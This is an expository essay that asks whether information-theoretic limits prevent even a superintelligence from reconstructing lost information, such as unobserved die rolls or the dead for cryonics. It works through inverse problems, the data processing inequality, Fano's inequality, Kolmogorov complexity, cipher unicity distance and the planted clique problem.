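# Do information-theoretic limits on reconstruction bind a superintelligence?

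## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

An inverse problem is the task of working out a cause from its observed effects. Seismologists solve one when they infer the structure of the Earth's interior from the arrival times of earthquake waves, and historians solve less exact ones from documents. Some of these problems defeat every investigator, however skilled, because several different causes would have left exactly the same effects. A superintelligence is a reasoner far more capable than any human. Whether it could identify the true cause in such cases depends on the evidence at least as much as on its intelligence.

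A short argument on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to rationality and artificial intelligence, set out both positions. In *Open Thread, Jul. 13* (2015), a reader in South Africa asked about cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that later technology can revive them. The reader knew of no local facility comparable to Alcor, an American cryonics organisation. The reader also wondered whether, if revival would need an AI powerful enough to repair the damage anyway, that AI could rebuild the person from brain scans, a genome and a daily journal. One participant replied that even a "powerful enough" AI "cannot recover information that no longer exists". Another answered that technically it can, through inference, since everything we have recovered about history is inference too.

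The sceptical side then asked whether, if someone rolled a die ten times without looking, a powerful enough AI could infer the results a day later. The other side countered with a typed sentence, "This is not real?y true", in which readers can supply the letter that the question mark replaced.

Each example pulls intuition its own way because the surroundings of the lost item differ. English spelling is repetitive, and anyone who knows the language finds only one sensible word that fits "real?y". The letter has gone, but the other letters and the reader's vocabulary still determine it. Die rolls have no spelling. If they left no trace, every sequence of ten fits the rest of the world equally well, and a guess at the whole run has about one chance in sixty million. (The tenth result may of course still be lying face up on the table. That nobody looked does not mean that nothing recorded the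 outcome.)

Part of the dispute was therefore about the word "exists". The sceptical side said that if an agent can infer some information, then by definition the information still exists. The other side preferred to say that inference had recovered something absent from the reader's physical surroundings. That difference is only in wording, but the disagreement about the die is substantive. The participant wrote that a future AI could generate many sample histories, and that if the rolls had affected nothing, any sequence it picked would be equally good. This doesn't answer the original question of which sequence occurred, which would still matter to someone who had bet on the fourth roll.

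The same substitution happens with pictures. The sceptical side had compared recovery by inference to Hollywood image enhancement, where a few blurred pixels turn into a sharp photograph. Quanta Magazine (2023) calls the film device a frustrating fiction, because there is no more data in an image once it has been enlarged too far. Duke University's *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More 60 Times Sharper* (2020) describes a system that raises the resolution of a blurred face up to 64 times by "imagining" pores and eyelashes that the input did not contain. This works if the aim is a face that looks real, but the invented details don't help a police officer who needs to know what a particular person looks like.

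### Working back from a shadow

Suppose the sun is directly overhead and an unseen object casts a round shadow on the ground. The observer wants to reconstruct the object's shape, which is called the target. The forward map is the rule or process that turns a cause into the observed evidence. Here it is the geometry that flattens a solid body into its outline. Working out the shadow from the object is easy. A ball casts a disc, and so does a can standing on its end or a cone standing on its base, while a cubic box casts a square.

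Applying the rule in reverse, from shadow to object, gives a list of possible objects. The observer can rule out the box, but the ball, the can and the cone all remain, along with coins, plates and anything else that is round from above. This list is the candidate set, which contains every target that could have produced the evidence. Having more than one candidate is called non-uniqueness. Mathematicians call the forward map in such cases non-injective, which means that it sends different inputs to the same output. The shadow contains no trace of the object's height, so even a clever observer cannot recover the height from it.

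Forensic image analysts use the same method. Forensic Focus' *Unscrambling Pixels* describes restoration as modelling a specific defect mathematically, such as a blur or a lens distortion, and then inverting the model to approach the picture without the defect. The method relies on what the picture already contains. It will never produce a readable licence plate from three white pixels, because a great many plates would have produced the same three pixels.

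### Four difficulties that people confuse

When someone calls a reconstruction impossible, the obstacle may be any of four kinds, and unlimited computing power removes only the first.

The simplest obstacle is computing time. Suppose someone multiplies two prime numbers and announces the product, 8,633. Only 89 and 97 give that product, and a patient person can find them by trial division. A 600-digit product of two primes also has only one such pair, but no publicly known method could find it on an ordinary computer in a useful time. The evidence still determines the answer completely, and the investigator lacks only the time to compute it.

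Noise is random disturbance that enters the evidence on its way from the cause to the observer, whereas distortion is systematic. *The Telephone Theorem*, a LessWrong essay on how information travels through physical systems, gives the example of inferring a toaster's temperature from the surrounding air. If the air is systematically cooler than the toaster, an observer can adjust for the difference and recover the original temperature. Small air currents also push the reading up and down unpredictably, and the observer can't subtract these errors without knowing their size. Averaging repeated readings can reduce them. When the errors are independent and average out to zero, the mean of 100 readings has a typical error one tenth that of a single reading.

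Instability means that a tiny error in the evidence causes a large error in the reconstruction, even where the exact answer is unique. Take two unknown numbers, x and y, and two measurements:

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 1. If the second instrument reads 2.0002 instead, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 2, so an error of one part in twenty thousand has reduced x to zero and doubled y. A faster computer would get the same wrong answer. Large errors like this require both noise, which is a fault in the evidence, and instability, which is a property of the forward map. If the readings are exact, an agent that can calculate to any precision loses nothing to instability.

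The remaining obstacle is non-uniqueness, which persists even with exact readings and unlimited computation. A thousand photographs of the round shadow would sharpen its edge but would not show whether a ball or a can cast it. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems that limit what AI systems can do, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) class shortages of memory and computing power as intractability. They use a separate class, indistinguishability, for cases where a non-injective process produced the data, and in those cases, they write, no amount of data makes identification possible. They also separate this obstacle from the ordinary difficulty of induction, where finite experience leaves many theories open. Further experience can narrow those theories, in the limit, only to a class whose members fit all the data equally well.

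"No amount of data" here means no amount of output from the same process. A lamp shining from the side would add a new forward map, and the shadow it cast would be enough to tell the ball from the can.

Jacques Hadamard, a French mathematician, gave the classic test for problems of this sort in the early twentieth century. A problem is well-posed if it meets three conditions:

1. A solution exists.
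2. There is only one solution.
3. The solution depends continuously on the data, so that one can keep the change in the answer as small as one likes by keeping the change in the data small enough.

If the first condition fails, no candidate fits the evidence, usually because noise has corrupted it or the investigator has the wrong forward map. If the second fails, more than one candidate fits. The third requires only that the solution vary continuously with the readings. The two equations above meet this condition, but their solution can magnify an error in the readings ten thousand times, and mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned. The third condition can fail outright in problems with infinitely many unknowns, such as undoing the blur of a continuous image, where even an arbitrarily small error can grow without bound. Hadamard's list does not address how much computation a problem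 requires. Factoring the 600-digit number, with the smaller prime listed first, has exactly one answer but is still out of practical reach.

### Measuring uncertainty in bits

A candidate set records only which candidates survive. Most investigators also think some survivors are more likely than others, which probabilities can express. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives the candidates before it sees the evidence, and its posterior is the set it gives them afterwards. To get the posterior using Bayes's rule, the agent multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability that this candidate would have produced the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A participant in *Open Thread, Jul. 13* applied the idea to diaries, which are not always accurate. On this view, a reconstructing system would estimate how likely any given person would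 have been to write an entry, rather than take the entry at face value.

The hidden object can serve as a worked example. Let it be a ball, a can, a cone or a box, with a prior probability of 1/4 each. Entropy is the uncertainty about a quantity, in bits. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of n equally likely candidates is log₂ n bits, so it is 2 bits for the four objects, and two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right one. If the shadow is square, the object is the box and the entropy falls to zero. If the shadow is round, the box is ruled out, the probability of each of the other three objects rises to 1/3, and the entropy falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

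Before looking, the agent expects a round shadow with probability 3/4, so on average it will be left with 3/4 × 1.585, or about 1.19, bits of uncertainty. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Between object and shadow it is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. To name the object correctly every time, the agent would need the full 2 bits, and the shadow supplies less than half of that on average.

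Now the prior changes, but the shadow is still round. The object comes from a shop whose stock is 97 per cent balls and one per cent each of cans, cones and boxes. After the round shadow, the probability of a ball is 97/99, about 98 per cent. The agent can name the object with some confidence, but the shadow doesn't distinguish balls from cans, so the agent favours a ball over a can only because it knows the shop's stock.

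The missing letter is a case of this kind. A letter drawn at random from an alphabet of 26 has an entropy of about 4.7 bits. In ordinary English the entropy is far lower, because the neighbouring text narrows the options. A comment on *Is Cryonics Necessary*, a LessWrong post, cites from memory an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, of no more than about one bit per letter. In the middle of "real?y" the entropy is close to zero, so the letter can be recovered almost with certainty. For the die, if no trace of the rolls reaches the agent, the mutual information between the rolls and everything the agent observes is also zero, but this means that the observations don't help the agent infer the rolls, and its posterior is the same as its prior.

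A single observation can make an agent less certain than it was. If 97 per cent of the shop's stock had been boxes, the agent would have started with an entropy of only 0.24 bits. A round shadow would have raised it to 1.585 bits by ruling out boxes and leaving three equally likely possibilities. Mutual information guarantees only that the agent's uncertainty does not increase on average across the observations it might make.

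### What "superintelligent" can mean

A superintelligence might surpass people at thinking or at gathering evidence, and the LessWrong exchange did not separate the two. The argument against recovery is clearest for thinking alone. An unbounded agent is an idealised reasoner with unlimited computation but a fixed body of evidence. It factors the 600-digit number immediately and compares every candidate with the data, however many candidates there are. Theorists already use similar idealisations. *I Dream of AIXI*, another LessWrong page, presents AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, as the structure of intelligence when computation approaches infinity. Unlike the unbounded agent, AIXI also chooses actions and so receives new observations.

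An unbounded agent is a useful yardstick, though nobody could build one. If it cannot exceed a certain success rate from given evidence and a given prior, no weaker reasoner with the same evidence and prior can expect to exceed it either. People resist this more than they should. In a comment on *The Allegory of the Hospital*, a LessWrong story, the writer gives the moral that all the information one has may still be too little for a good answer. The writer's example is the problem of induction, the doubt whether past experience can justify predictions. Some people reject the problem because it would mean they don't know for sure that the sun will rise tomorrow, when they might instead consider whether they really don't know it for sure.

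A real superintelligence would presumably seek more evidence, and it could build instruments to get it. This changes the problem itself. Mind Matters (2020) describes the world's worst camera, which has a single light sensor and reduces a small patch of the scene to one number. One reading reveals almost nothing about the scene. But if someone keeps moving the camera to random positions, the readings can be combined into a picture, even though many of the patches overlap. More evidence also identifies the hidden object, because a shadow from overhead and another from the side together distinguish all four shapes.

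Some ties remain even after this. No collection of shadows distinguishes a solid ball from a hollow one, so the agent would have to weigh the ball or cut it open. It can do so because the ball still exists, whereas the die rolls are over and the people whom *Resurrection through simulation* proposes to bring back by retracing history in a computer are dead. When the target is in the past, a new measurement can examine only the traces that remain.

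## Why thinking harder cannot add information

Suppose an agent has collected every trace of a past event that it can reach, and can now only think. Three short proofs show that there are limits to what its thinking can achieve. The simplest uses no probabilities. Another concerns how much information an answer can contain, and the last gives the best possible chance of naming the target.

### Two causes with the same evidence

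Suppose two targets, x₁ and x₂, produce identical evidence y, so that F(x₁) = F(x₂) = y, where F is the forward map. In the shadow example, x₁ could be the ball, x₂ the can and y the round shadow. A reconstruction method is a rule g that maps evidence to an answer. It receives y whichever object is there, so it returns the same answer, g(y), in both cases. That answer can't be both a ball and a can, so the method is wrong about at least one of them.

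Adding randomness to the method doesn't remove this limit. The method may sometimes answer "ball" and sometimes "can", but the probability of each answer depends only on y, which is the same for both objects. If it answers "ball" 70 per cent of the time when the object is a ball, it does the same when the object is a can, so it identifies the can correctly at most 30 per cent of the time. If n candidates produce the same y, the method names at least one of them with probability 1/n or less.

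Often an investigator would be content with an answer that is close. Let d measure the distance between targets. Going from x₁ to x₂ by way of the method's answer can't be shorter than going directly, so

d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(x₁, g(y)) + d(g(y), x₂)

The two terms on the right are the method's errors in the two cases. They add up to at least d(x₁, x₂), so the larger error is at least half the distance between the targets. For example, a coin 2 mm thick and a can 120 mm tall can cast the same shadow from above. Any estimate of the object's height from that shadow is therefore wrong by at least 59 mm for one of them, and an estimate of 61 mm has the smallest worst-case error. When the targets are images, the worst error is at least half the distance between the two images that are farthest apart among those giving the same measurements.

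This argument concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often it arises. If cans are rare, a method that always answers "ball" is nearly always right. Accounting for that requires probabilities.

### The data processing inequality

Let X be the target, Y the evidence and Z whatever the agent produces from the evidence, which could be a guess, a report or a simulated history. The agent has no access to X except through Y. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, express this condition by saying that Y "screens off" X from Z. Once someone knows Y, learning X as well makes no difference to the probabilities of Z. Mathematicians write the arrangement as X → Y → Z and call it a Markov chain. Under this condition the data processing inequality holds:

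I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

In words, the agent's output contains no more information about the target than the evidence did.

The proof also uses the conditional entropy H(X|Y), which is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone sees Y. In the example with four equally likely objects, it was 1.19 bits. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing Y, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). For someone who has already seen Y, the further reduction from also seeing Z is I(X;Z|Y) = H(X|Y) − H(X|Y,Z).

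Adding these two reductions gives the total reduction from Y and Z together, because the H(X|Y) terms cancel. This is the chain rule for mutual information, and it works in either order. Lecture notes from IISc, the Indian Institute of Science, prove the inequality by writing out both:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is zero, because Z adds nothing about X for someone who already has Y. Setting the two lines equal leaves

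I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Since I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y). The difference between them is the information that the agent threw away.

In the shadow example, Y provides 0.81 bits about the object. An agent that reports "round" or "square" preserves all of that information, while one that reports only that there was a shadow preserves none. An analysis of the shadow, however long, can contain at most 0.81 bits about the object.

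The survey *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives an intuitive reason for this. A function can only rename the possible values of the evidence one for one, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, or merge some of them, which may reduce it. Merging is sometimes harmless. Notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago describe an investigator who uses a series of coin tosses to work out which of two possible values is the coin's probability of heads. The number of heads preserves all the relevant information, so the investigator can discard the order of the tosses.

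People can learn things by analysing data even though analysis adds no information, because conditional entropy already assumes every deduction that the evidence supports. Given the product 8,633, for instance, the conditional entropy of its two prime factors is zero even for someone who hasn't found them yet. Analysis helps a limited reasoner find such conclusions.

### The best possible guess

Mutual information does not translate directly into a success rate. For that there is a more direct bound. Suppose the agent sees evidence y and names a candidate. Its chance of being right is the posterior probability of that candidate, which is at most the largest posterior probability that any candidate has. Averaging over the evidence that might have turned up gives

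P(correct) ≤ Σ_y P(y) · max_x P(x|y)

An agent that always names the most probable candidate reaches this bound exactly, so nobody can improve on it.

With the four equally likely objects, a square shadow identifies the box and a round one leaves three candidates, so the agent's success rate is 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3), or one half. In the shop where 97 per cent of the stock is balls, the same calculation gives 98 per cent. The agent does better there even though the shadow supplies only 0.08 bits on average, a tenth of what it supplied before, because the agent already knows that nearly all the stock is balls.

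The die rolls from the LessWrong dispute make a cleaner test. Ten rolls can come out in 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 ways, all equally likely, with an entropy of 25.8 bits. Suppose that a single trace survives, a note that the rolls added up to 35. To count the sequences that fit, subtract one from every roll, so that each lies between 0 and 5 and the total is 25. Ignoring the upper limit of 5, there are C(34,9) ways to do this, where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Removing the sequences that break the limit, and correcting for those that this removes more than once, gives

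C(34,9) − 10·C(28,9) + 45·C(22,9) − 120·C(16,9) + 210·C(10,9)

= 52,451,256 − 69,069,000 + 22,383,900 − 1,372,800 + 2,100

= 4,395,456

A total of 35 leaves 4,395,456 possible sequences, with an entropy of 22.1 bits. These sequences were equally likely before the total was known, and each is certain to produce that total, so by Bayes's rule they remain equally likely. No reasoner can therefore have a better than 1 in 4,395,456 chance of guessing the right one.

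Other totals would have helped more. If the total had been 60, the agent would have known that every roll was a six. There are 51 possible totals, from 10 to 60. Whatever its method, the agent names one sequence for each total, so it can be right for at most 51 of the 60 million sequences. Before it reads the note, its chance of being right is therefore at most about one in 1.2 million.

### Fano's inequality

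In larger problems, finding the most probable candidate for every possible piece of evidence may be impractical, while an estimate of the remaining entropy is available. Fano's inequality turns that entropy into a minimum rate of error. Let n be the number of candidates and Pₑ the probability that the agent's answer is wrong. Then

h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(n − 1) ≥ H(X|Y)

where h(Pₑ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability Pₑ. A lecture handout from the University of Cambridge (2025) states a slightly looser version for any estimator whatever, and proves it by introducing a variable that records whether the answer was wrong.

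Someone who has the agent's answer and wants to find the true target can first ask whether the answer is right, which settles at most h(Pₑ) bits of uncertainty. If it is right, there is nothing more to learn. If it is wrong, which happens with probability Pₑ, at most n − 1 candidates remain, with an entropy of at most log₂(n − 1) bits. The left side of the inequality is therefore at least as large as the uncertainty about the target that remains given the answer. By the data processing inequality, that uncertainty is at least H(X|Y), because the agent computed its answer from Y.

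Since h(Pₑ) is never more than one bit, a simpler version follows, which lecture slides by Xie also write in terms of mutual information:

Pₑ ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂ n = (H(X) − I(X;Y) − 1) / log₂ n

This simple formula is convenient but loose. For the four objects, it gives an error rate of at least 9 per cent, but the true minimum is 50 per cent. For the dice with a total of 35, it gives 95 per cent, while the full inequality gives exactly 1 − 1/4,395,456. A low value from the simple formula therefore doesn't show that reconstruction will succeed.

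### Why the method makes no difference

These proofs don't depend on how the agent gets from the evidence to its answer. For the dice, a method amounts to a table with 51 rows, each pairing a possible total with a guessed sequence of rolls. The bound covers every such table, including those nobody would think of using.

A faster machine fills in its table sooner, but the proof already covers that table. Using private randomness, meaning random numbers independent of the rolls, amounts to picking a table at random, and the average success rate of several tables can't exceed that of the best one. Random numbers taken from a film of the dice wouldn't be private, because they would be evidence about the rolls.

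A halting oracle is a more extreme case. It is an imaginary device that determines whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so an agent with a halting oracle could compute functions that no ordinary computer can, however fast. It still could not improve its odds on the dice, because the proofs cover all functions from evidence to answers, computable or not. (If the evidence varies continuously, the probabilistic proofs also require the function to be regular enough for its success rate to exist, a very mild condition.) Sober and Steel remark that the inequality would apply even to disembodied spirits, so long as they changed probabilistically.

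### Single objects and mathematical targets

Mutual information is an average over targets that might have occurred, each with its own probability. History happened only once, and it isn't obvious which distribution, if any, produced it. Algorithmic information theory avoids this difficulty by measuring the information in single objects. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have a very short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The mutual information of two objects is then

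I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

which is the number of bits that one saves by describing them together.

Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper that first appeared in 1984, shows that neither computation nor chance can increase this quantity appreciably. "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" is the paper's summary. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a proof for ordinary computation. Suppose a program q turns the evidence x into an output z. One way to describe y to a person who has x is to send q, so that the person can compute z, followed by a description of y that makes use of z. The shortest description of y from x is therefore no longer than these two parts together, and it follows that

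I(z:y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(q)

up to a constant. (Strictly, the person should have the shortest programs for x and z, rather than the objects themselves.)

The term K(q) is needed because a program may have the answer written into it, and running the program would then add information that the evidence lacked. The program's length limits how much it can add.

Random processing can add information about y only by luck, and the probability that it adds d bits is at most on the order of 2⁻ᵈ. For example, guessing 20 missing bits by tossing a coin succeeds about once in a million attempts.

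This version is useless for ten die rolls because its constants depend on the programming language chosen and may well exceed the 25.8 bits in question. It becomes informative for long objects, where it usually agrees with the older theory. If a simple rule generates the probabilities, the average algorithmic mutual information is close to the ordinary mutual information.

The algorithmic version adds most when the target is mathematical, such as a list of which programs up to some length eventually halt. Mathematics fixes every entry, so the list has zero entropy, and the data processing inequality does not limit a reasoner trying to find it. Yet no algorithm can produce such lists for every length. Levin's law still applies, because the list contains information in the algorithmic sense.

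Levin points out in *Forbidden Information* that chance can sometimes succeed where algorithms fail, when many different outputs would count as success. For example, no program can generate ever longer strings that resist compression to half their length, since the program would itself be a short description of them, but rolling dice does this easily. Kurt Gödel proved that no algorithm can extend the standard axioms of arithmetic into a consistent theory that settles every arithmetical question, but his proof left open whether some other process could. Levin's answer is that any theory that settles all the statements of n bits must contain nearly n bits of information about one particular mathematically defined sequence, and a random process has only about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing that information.

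Levin proposes an Independence Postulate to cover every kind of physical process. Under the postulate, if an n-bit mathematical definition specifies one sequence, and k bits of directions are enough to locate another in the physical world, then their mutual information is less than n + k + c, where c is a small constant. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) describes the aim as showing that nobody could obtain a completion of arithmetic by any physical means. Levin accepts that the postulate can't be proved and compares it to the principle that one can't generate power from uniform heat. The support for it is that the physical processes we understand reduce to deterministic and random steps, neither of which can increase information about a chosen target.

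An agent with a halting oracle could write out the list of halting programs with no evidence at all. Levin's law doesn't rule this out, because it assumes computable processing and the oracle isn't computable. *Forbidden Information* notes that the law holds again if every program in the definitions may also consult the oracle. On that measure, the list of halting programs contains very little information, but a long series of die rolls almost certainly contains as much as before.

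Even an ordinary computer can appear to break the law if it never has to finish. *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (Vereshchagin, 2019) describes a machine that starts with a number n, runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel, and prints each result as it comes. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, but the finished list contains at least about n bits of information. This does not contradict the law, because the machine gives no sign of when the list is complete. Anyone who could tell when it was complete could solve the halting problem for those programs.

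### The four assumptions

The mathematics is secure, but its application to a given case may not be. Sober and Steel call the data processing inequality an a priori truth and add that whether a given system satisfies its conditions is an empirical matter. The argument that a superintelligence could not identify the true cause of some evidence rests on four assumptions:

1. Several candidates fit the evidence.
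2. Prior knowledge does not single one out.
3. Nothing else correlated with the target reaches the agent.
4. Success means identifying the actual target.

If only one candidate fits, as with a total of 60 on the dice, the argument fails completely for an unbounded agent. Sober and Steel discuss an example from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could know the past as clearly as the future. They point out that deterministic laws would not be enough for this, because if two different pasts led to the same present, even perfect knowledge of the present would not tell the intellect which one had happened.

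Prior knowledge weakens this conclusion but does not remove it. Sober and Steel describe a system with two states, 0 and 1. A past state of 0 leads to a present state of 0 with probability 0.96, and a past state of 1 leads to a present state of 1 with probability 0.98. Observing 0 now therefore favours a past of 0 by a factor of 0.96/0.02, or 48. If the two pasts were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of 0 is 98 per cent. If 0 had a prior probability of only 1 per cent, its posterior is 33 per cent, and the agent should still bet on 1. When prior knowledge strongly favours one candidate, the agent will usually be right, but it is not guaranteed to be, and its success rate depends on how good the prior is.

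The assumption that nothing else reaches the agent is probably the hardest to establish, because it concerns everything the agent might come across. All three proofs assume that Y is all the evidence. If information about the target can reach the agent by another route, Y has to include that information too, and the limit may then be much weaker. Notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list the principle that more data never reduces mutual information. Sometimes a small addition is enough to determine the target exactly. The note of the total leaves 4.4 million possible sequences, and a witness who remembers the first nine rolls leaves six possibilities for the tenth, but together they determine all ten rolls.

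Sober and Steel make the same point about evolution. Information can only stay the same or shrink along a single line of descent, but an ancient ancestor may have a hundred living descendants while a more recent one has two. The hundred together may reveal more about the ancient ancestor than about the recent one, because most of them descend from the ancient ancestor through lines that don't include the recent one.

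Lastly, changing what counts as success changes the target. Anyone can produce a sequence of ten rolls that adds up to 35, such as five threes and five fours. An agent with the note can also be certain that the actual rolls averaged 3.5 and that an odd number of them were odd, because both facts hold for all 4.4 million candidates. The note barely helps with other questions. Someone guessing the fourth roll would have a 16.7 per cent chance of being right without the note and a 17.5 per cent chance with it.

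## What unlimited computation can recover

The argument against recovery assumes that several candidates fit the evidence. An investigator who has failed to find an answer can easily believe this when it is false, because a problem with one well-hidden solution may look just like one with thousands. Ciphers show the difference clearly because their designers set out to hide the message, and one can often count how many messages fit an intercepted text.

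### Three kinds of cipher

A one-time pad hides a message by adding a random letter to each of its letters. These random letters are called the key, which the sender and receiver agree on in advance and use only once. Letters count as numbers from A = 0 to Z = 25, and sums above 25 start again from 0. The key QXKBM turns NORTH into DLBUT, but the key LXHBM also turns SOUTH into DLBUT, and both keys are equally likely. Every five-letter string has a key that turns it into DLBUT, so a person who intercepts DLBUT can't rule out any of the 26⁵ = 11,881,376 possible strings.

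Shannon calls this perfect secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). It means the posterior probability of every message equals its prior probability, whatever cryptogram (enciphered text) arrives. An interceptor who thought NORTH was 90 per cent likely beforehand still thinks so afterwards. The mutual information between message and cryptogram is zero, as it was for die rolls that left no trace.

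Perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as messages, because any message must be able to produce any cryptogram, and a given message needs a different key for each one. A single random bit can hide a "yes" or "no", but a long correspondence needs an equally long key. If the sender uses the same key twice, subtracting one cryptogram from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between two English texts. Breaking this is much like breaking a running key cipher, in which the key is itself a passage of ordinary prose, and Shannon reports that such ciphers usually have a unique solution.

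A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with a fixed partner throughout the message. There are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, so if all are equally likely, the key has an entropy of log₂ 26! ≈ 88.4 bits. A computer testing a billion keys a second would need nearly 13 billion years to try them all. Yet about 28 letters of ciphertext are usually enough to leave only one key that gives a readable message.

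Let M be the message, K the key and E the cryptogram. A person who knows M and K can work out E, and a person who knows E and K can work out M, so the two pairs have the same total entropy. The sender chooses the key independently of the message, which gives

H(M) + H(K) = H(E) + H(K|E)

H(K|E) = H(K) − [H(E) − H(M)]

A cryptogram of N letters has an entropy of at most 4.7N bits, since log₂ 26 is 4.7. English text has far less, about 1.5 bits per letter on a common estimate. The difference of 3.2 bits per letter is the redundancy of English, and it limits how fast the uncertainty about the key can fall:

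H(K|E) ≥ 88.4 − 3.2N

The right side reaches zero at N = 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters. Shannon calls this length the unicity distance.

The inequality shows only that shorter cryptograms leave the key uncertain. Longer ones normally determine it because only the correct key turns them into plausible English. Suppose a wrong key turns a cryptogram of N letters into roughly random letters. Only about 2^(1.5N) of the 2^(4.7N) possible strings are plausible English, so a wrong key produces plausible English with probability about 2^(−3.2N). The expected number of wrong keys that produce plausible English is therefore about 2^(88.4 − 3.2N), which is around one at the unicity distance and about one trillionth at 40 letters.

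The figure of 28 depends on the estimate of redundancy. If English carried only one bit per letter, the distance would be 24 letters. Shannon assumed a lower redundancy of about 2.3 bits per letter, which by the same division would give 38. His estimate was about 27 because he corrected for the letters that a short message doesn't use, since the part of the key that covers them has no effect. In experiments, it was usually easy to find several solutions for 20 letters, while 30 nearly always left only one, which puts the true value between 20 and 30.

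The narrowing is easiest to follow in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places and so has only 26 keys. Shannon opened a book at random and took a passage that began in the middle of "increases". With no letters to go on, the uncertainty about the key was 4.7 bits. It fell to 4.1, 3.2, 2.0 and 0.9 bits after one, two, three and four letters, and to zero after the fifth. After four letters, the correct reading had a probability of 37 per cent and an incorrect one had 63 per cent, so even a perfect reasoner would have chosen the wrong one.

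Intercepting more text helps only because English is redundant. If every letter in a language were equally likely and independent of the others, any decipherment would be as plausible as any other, and no amount of ciphertext would be enough to break a substitution cipher. Removing the vowels before enciphering reduces the redundancy, and Shannon estimates that this would make the unicity distance (the length of ciphertext needed to single out one solution) three or four times as long.

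In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages and keeps a private key for decrypting them. In a miniature version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key could be the number 8,633 from the first section paired with the number 5. To send the number 42, the sender raises it to the fifth power, divides by 8,633 and transmits the remainder, which is 4,878. An eavesdropper can encrypt every number from 0 to 8,632 in the same way and will find that only 42 gives 4,878. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and mix random digits into the message so that nobody can just test likely guesses. An unbounded agent would test every possible message with every choice of random digits.

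It would succeed because any public-key scheme that always decrypts correctly leaves only one message that fits the encrypted text. If two messages could produce the same encrypted text under the same public key, the receiver could not tell them apart either, and would sometimes decrypt incorrectly. (Some schemes allow a tiny chance of failure.) The receiver of a one-time pad also decrypts correctly, but uses a key that the eavesdropper has no way to calculate. With public-key encryption, the eavesdropper lacks only the time to calculate the key, as with the 600-digit product in the first section.

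### A hidden group in a crowd

Ciphers are designed to be hard to break, but similar barriers seem to arise in ordinary statistics. In the planted clique problem, a coin toss for each pair among n people decides whether they know each other. Then k of the people are chosen at random and introduced to one another, so that they form a clique, a group in which everyone knows everyone else. The investigator sees the finished network and has to name the k people.

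Some cliques also arise by chance. The expected number of chance cliques of size k is the number of possible groups multiplied by the probability that all the coin tosses within a group come up right:

C(n,k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2)

For large n this falls from enormous to tiny when k is near 2 log₂ n, or about 40 in a crowd of a million. A planted clique clearly larger than that is the only one of its size, so the network determines who belongs to it. If the planted clique is smaller, many chance cliques look like it. The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) notes that 2 log₂ n is the proven threshold for detecting whether a clique was planted. Researchers expect the same threshold for identifying its members, but Wein knows of no proof that smaller cliques are unidentifiable.

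Finding the clique is much harder. A million people can form about 10¹⁹² groups of 40. Methods faster than checking every group look for a statistical trace of the clique. Each person knows about 500,000 others, typically give or take 500. A planted clique of 10,000 gives each member about 5,000 extra acquaintances, so its members are the people who know the most others. A clique of 40 adds only about 20, which is too few to stand out from the random variation.

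More refined methods combine weak signs from the whole network, but all the known fast ones need a clique of at least some fixed fraction of √n. For a million people, √n is 1,000. "Fast" here means polynomial-time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives a method that needs a clique of only about 0.33√n and is nearly as quick as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The previous record for comparably quick methods was 0.61√n.

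With more computation, the investigator can find smaller cliques. One way is to guess that certain people belong to the clique and keep only those who know all of them. Each correct guess removes about half the crowd but none of the clique, which makes the clique easier to see in what remains. Most guesses are wrong, however, so the investigator has to try many. Using refinements of this and other ideas, Kunisky and Mao can find cliques of about 0.076√n in roughly n^4.2 steps, where the best earlier method took about n⁵. For a million people, that would mean a clique of 76 and about 10²⁵ steps. These figures are only rough illustrations, because the results describe how the work grows with n. As the crowd grows, the gap widens between the smallest clique that is the only one of its size and the cliques these methods can find. With a trillion people, a clique a little larger than 80 is the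 only one of its size, but √n is a million.

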